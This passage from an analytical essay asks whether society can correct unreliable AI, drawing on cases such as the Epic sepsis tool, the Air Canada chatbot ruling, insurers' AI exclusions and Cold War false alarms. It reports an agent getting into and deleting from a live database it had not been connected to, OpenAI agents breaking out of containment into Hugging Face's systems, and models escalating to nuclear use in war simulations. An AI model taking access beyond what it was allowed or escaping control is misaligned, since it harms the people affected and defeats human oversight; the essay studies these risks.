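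Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who worked on agents' reliability, develop the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but hospitals, courts and banks take a long time to change how they work, especially where a mistake could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

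They also argue that a system must prove reliable on minor tasks before people let it make more important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off. Competition can also favour caution. Among the companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

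One of their examples is a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly copying diagnoses doctors had already made. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It also raised the alarm for 18% of all patients, and about seven in eight of those alarms were false.

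Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it is also an example of a poor system being widely adopted. Outsiders found the fault and Epic later revised the tool, but hundreds of hospitals were already using it when the Michigan study came out, despite the field's strict rules and expert users.

Where nobody controls access, a system can get it without first being shown to be reliable. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but an engineer can connect a coding agent to a live database in an afternoon, and PocketOS's agent got into one without being connected to it. A system's success at small jobs is also weak evidence that it won't cause a rare disaster, as the Therac-25 showed.

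Narayanan and Kapoor accept that correction can fail. They contrast transport, where a crash is easy to trace to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the algorithms do. They also leave military AI out of their argument.

### Who pays for a mistake

Courts can make companies pay for their systems' mistakes, which gives companies a reason to prevent them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not allow claims after travel, as stated on a page linked in the same answer. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

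The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls this "a remarkable submission", because it treats the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers need not check one part against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The airline never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.)

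The tribunal rejected an obvious excuse, but such small awards are a weak deterrent. Moffatt waited 15 months for a sum that many people would not have pursued. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and ten had gone to the tribunal, Air Canada would have paid about C$8,100, and the other 990 passengers would have lost about C$644,000 in total. Complaints can still lead to repairs. A year before the ruling, the airline told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

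A company that pays to use a developer's model usually signs a contract that limits the developer's liability. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Other developers offer similar terms, though several protect customers against intellectual property claims.

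Suppose the shoe shop pays $2,400 a year for its model, and a mistake by the agent costs the shop's customers $300,000. The shop can recover at most $2,400 from the developer. If its insurer won't pay and it has only $50,000 of its own, the customers bear the remaining $247,600.

People with no contract may have an even harder time. The travellers who arrived to collect their cars after the PocketOS deletion had presumably never heard of the companies whose software had failed. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing for shared defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. Victims can sue for negligence, but they must prove it, and courts have had little time to settle what counts as reasonable care with an AI agent.

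### Why insurers are backing away

Insurers pay for accidents and can demand precautions, so they could give companies better reasons to be careful. Many building owners follow fire codes partly because they could not get fire insurance otherwise. An insurer could charge the shoe shop less if its AI agent's login did not allow deletions.

So far, many large insurers have been preparing to exclude AI-related damage from their policies instead. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to do this in corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it might be able to refuse to pay based on an unproven allegation that AI was involved.

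Insurers may have approval for the exclusions without using them. AIG asked for the option but told regulators it had no immediate plans to use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the three standard exclusions. Some may hold back for fear of losing customers, and older policies may cover AI because they don't mention it.

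Insurers worry most about a single fault that harms many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Tom's Hardware, said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's AI agent. He did not think it could absorb a thousand simultaneous losses caused by a fault in a shared model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The insurer can expect to pay $1 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $2 million in fewer than 2 years out of 1,000. If the shops all use the same AI model and all lose money when it fails, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer could easily go bankrupt in the second case.

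CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do. If so, insurers could provide a powerful correction by excluding AI from their policies, though this would also keep companies from using AI that does more good than harm. But a company that goes ahead without insurance can lose only what it owns, so a small firm with $50,000 may well take a risk that could cost other people $10 million.

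Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI, usually up to $25 million or $50 million, and some ask how a company manages its AI systems. It is uncertain whether this insurance will make AI safer. CSIS cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers had mostly competed on price and breadth of cover and had done little to enforce good security.

### Reports, rules and auditors

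People have to know about a fault before they can correct it. American aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, so engineers can learn about a danger before it kills anyone. CSIS recommends a similar database for AI, partly because insurers can't set sensible prices without knowing how often systems fail and how much the failures cost.

In October 2026 the US government's AI task force told AI developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Their reports may reveal dangerous behaviour during testing, but would reveal less about failures at the thousands of ordinary companies that use the models.

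The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for uses of AI it considers high-risk. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the EU postponed many of them. According to the National Law Review, the postponed duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

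According to the law firm CMS, standards and guidance for the EU's AI Act were late, and countries were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce it. Those are reasonable grounds for delay, since companies can't follow guidance that hasn't been written. But some of the Act's most important duties will begin more than six years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Other parts already apply, including bans on certain uses of AI. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on compensation for people harmed by AI.

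In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that they will also form internal teams by then and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

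Auditors may find faults that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore, though those who depend on its fees may hesitate to criticise it. Even an excellent audit of Anthropic would not have found the token in PocketOS's files.

These forms of correction take months or years, which is often fast enough because most harm from unreliable AI is limited and people can learn from it. A failure would probably become a catastrophe only if it did its damage before anyone could react, or built up so gradually that people failed to stop it in time.

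### When there are only minutes to decide

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. A president who wanted to respond before it landed would have only minutes to decide. Three false alarms during the Cold War, none of which involved AI, show how a faulty machine could contribute to a nuclear war.

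On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had put a training scenario into the computers that handled live warnings. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

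On 3 June 1980 the screens showed missiles again, but this time the number of missiles kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no attack, and the warning centre's displays did not match those elsewhere. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The same thing happened three days later.

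On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, though he said afterwards that he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

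Separate sensors exposed the first two errors, and Petrov's scepticism stopped the third from going further. AI could weaken both safeguards even if it made fewer mistakes than older equipment. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. If the same AI model interprets the data from both, and half of its false alarms affect both systems, this will happen about once every 200 days.

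Greater reliability could also make officers less sceptical. Petrov knew that his system was new and imperfect. An officer whose AI had given no false alarms for ten years would probably find it harder to dismiss a false one, much as the students in the simulated cockpit trusted their usually accurate aid. But a better system might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm.

It is hard to tell how safe the old arrangements were. A Senate report found that 147 false alarms in the 18 months from January 1979 were serious enough for American officers to consider whether an attack had begun. None led to war, but by the same 3/n rule that applies to test results, this shows only that the chance of war was below about 2% for each alarm. The true chance was probably much lower, since officers quickly dismissed most of them.

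### Language models in simulated wars

No government is known to have put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control decisions to use them. But models could influence such decisions by summarising intelligence or suggesting a response. Several researchers have therefore tested how models behave in invented crises.

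In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a model play all eight countries in a simulation. In each of 14 turns, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as one of its reasons for escalating.

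Newer models are more sophisticated but not obviously more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A test without a deadline would have made it look safe, which is a serious weakness in an adviser.

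These results are weak evidence about the chance of a real war. The researchers wrote the rules and chose which actions to offer. Payne's game also included accidents that made some moves more severe than the player had intended. The models may have treated the crises as fiction, and their training texts contain many stories and academic theories about escalation. They also made every decision, whereas a model used in a real crisis would probably advise people who could reject its suggestions.

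To judge whether models are unusually aggressive, we also need to know what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive and depended heavily on details of the scenario.

The argument that AI must prove reliable before it is given access is much weaker for systems that advise on nuclear war. Developers can test a self-driving car on thousands of ordinary journeys, but a government would have to test a nuclear adviser in simulations, and it might discover a rare error only during a real crisis.

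### Damage that adds up

A catastrophe could also build up over years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly causes an existential catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken governments, economies and public trust until society collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

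Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. AI faults that had seemed minor start to disrupt hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own problems to cooperate.

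Whether smaller harms add up like this depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose we measure damage to society on a scale from 0 to 100. If each year adds 5 points and people repair a tenth of the existing damage each year, the total will level off at 50, because at that point people repair 5 points a year. If each year adds 10 points instead, the total will rise towards 100.

Kasirzadeh adds that accumulated damage can weaken society's ability to repair itself. If people in the example could repair only a twentieth of the damage each year, even the original 5 points a year would push the total towards 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that such interactions are hard to predict and suggests monitoring different parts of society for signs that they are becoming fragile.

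One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is also evidence that a connected world can withstand a very large shock.

The scenario only partly supports Marcus. Unreliable AI makes the crisis worse, but a deliberate attack starts it, and AI that could replace so many workers would have to be quite capable. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers. They worry more about ordinary companies and governments using AI in ways that increase inequality or weaken democracy. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

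### Harm without a culprit

Critch and Russell (2023) also argue in *TASRA* that AI could do enormous harm without any single misaligned system. They classify risks by whose actions cause them and whether anyone intended the harm, and they include cases where nobody in particular is responsible. Their example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes.

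The flash crash was also an example of successful correction. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses the same day. Regulators later introduced more of these safeguards, known as circuit breakers. But many other kinds of damage can't be reversed as quickly as a fall in share prices.

An action that is harmless when one AI takes it can also become harmful when many copies take it, and a test of one copy would not reveal the problem. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that persuades someone to have lunch in Central Park. That person gets a pleasant walk, but if a million copies do the same, the park becomes terribly crowded.

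In another of their stories, employers use an algorithm to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested, and it wrongly flags innocent people who resemble past offenders. Some of them can't find work and turn to theft, and police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Suppose 10% of the rejected applicants would have been arrested anyway, and unemployment and extra policing raise this to 20%. Arrest records would then seem to confirm the algorithm's predictions. Ordinary accuracy tests would not catch its mistakes, because those mistakes helped to make the predictions true.

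In their most extreme story, the "production web", companies automate their management and then nearly everything else, because competitors that still employ people are slower and more expensive. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and people come to depend on them for basic needs. Gradually the companies stop serving human interests and use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, but nobody can shut them down. No single system plans this. But the story depends on software and robots that can do almost any human job, so it is about highly competent AI, not the kind that concerned Marcus in 2023.

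### Errors do not fight back

Extinction or a permanent loss of control still seems to require a competent AI because, as Carlsmith argued, nothing works against the people cleaning up after an accident. If a faulty AI system cuts off a city's water, engineers can bypass it and residents can bring in water by lorry, whereas a competent enemy would try to block the lorries.

Extinction is especially hard to cause by accident because people live in many different places and conditions. If 20 isolated regions each had an independent 50% chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that none survived would be about one in a million. The regions would be in much greater danger if they all depended on the same systems, but extinction would still happen only if everything survivors tried failed.

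The argument doesn't apply equally to every route, because something other than the AI may keep the harm going.

| Route | What keeps the harm going | Does it need highly competent AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | Weapons, and people who retaliate | No |
| Flawed help enables a biological attack | A germ that spreads and evolves | No, but the help must be good enough for the attack to succeed |
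| A shared fault stops essential services | People's dependence on those services | No, but people can try to repair them |
| Smaller harms lead to collapse | Weak institutions, conflict and attackers | Not always, though Kasirzadeh's scenario includes some |
| Automated companies squeeze people out | The companies | Yes |
| An AI with a wrong goal takes over | The AI | Yes |

The objection applies least to nuclear war, because people have already built the weapons and, after the first launch, would plan and carry out the retaliation themselves. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about fires and climate, and even if it is right, billions of people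 would survive. Unreliable AI could therefore contribute to one of the worst disasters in history without causing extinction.

Gradual harm only partly avoids the objection that people would correct the AI first. Those who benefit from an error can defend it. The maker of the Therac-25 insisted that overdoses were impossible, and Australian officials kept using an unlawful calculation for years. Critch and Russell compare a future AI industry to the oil industry, which people built but now find hard to regulate. Still, a company or government that defends a harmful system has rivals, critics and often voters, so it would struggle to keep the system going forever, especially if the system threatened the people defending it.

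Mistakes could also help a competent AI escape control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled, but they reached the internet through a flaw in the software meant to contain them. A company that relied on unreliable AI to build such software, or to watch for escape attempts, might leave a flaw that a more competent system could exploit.
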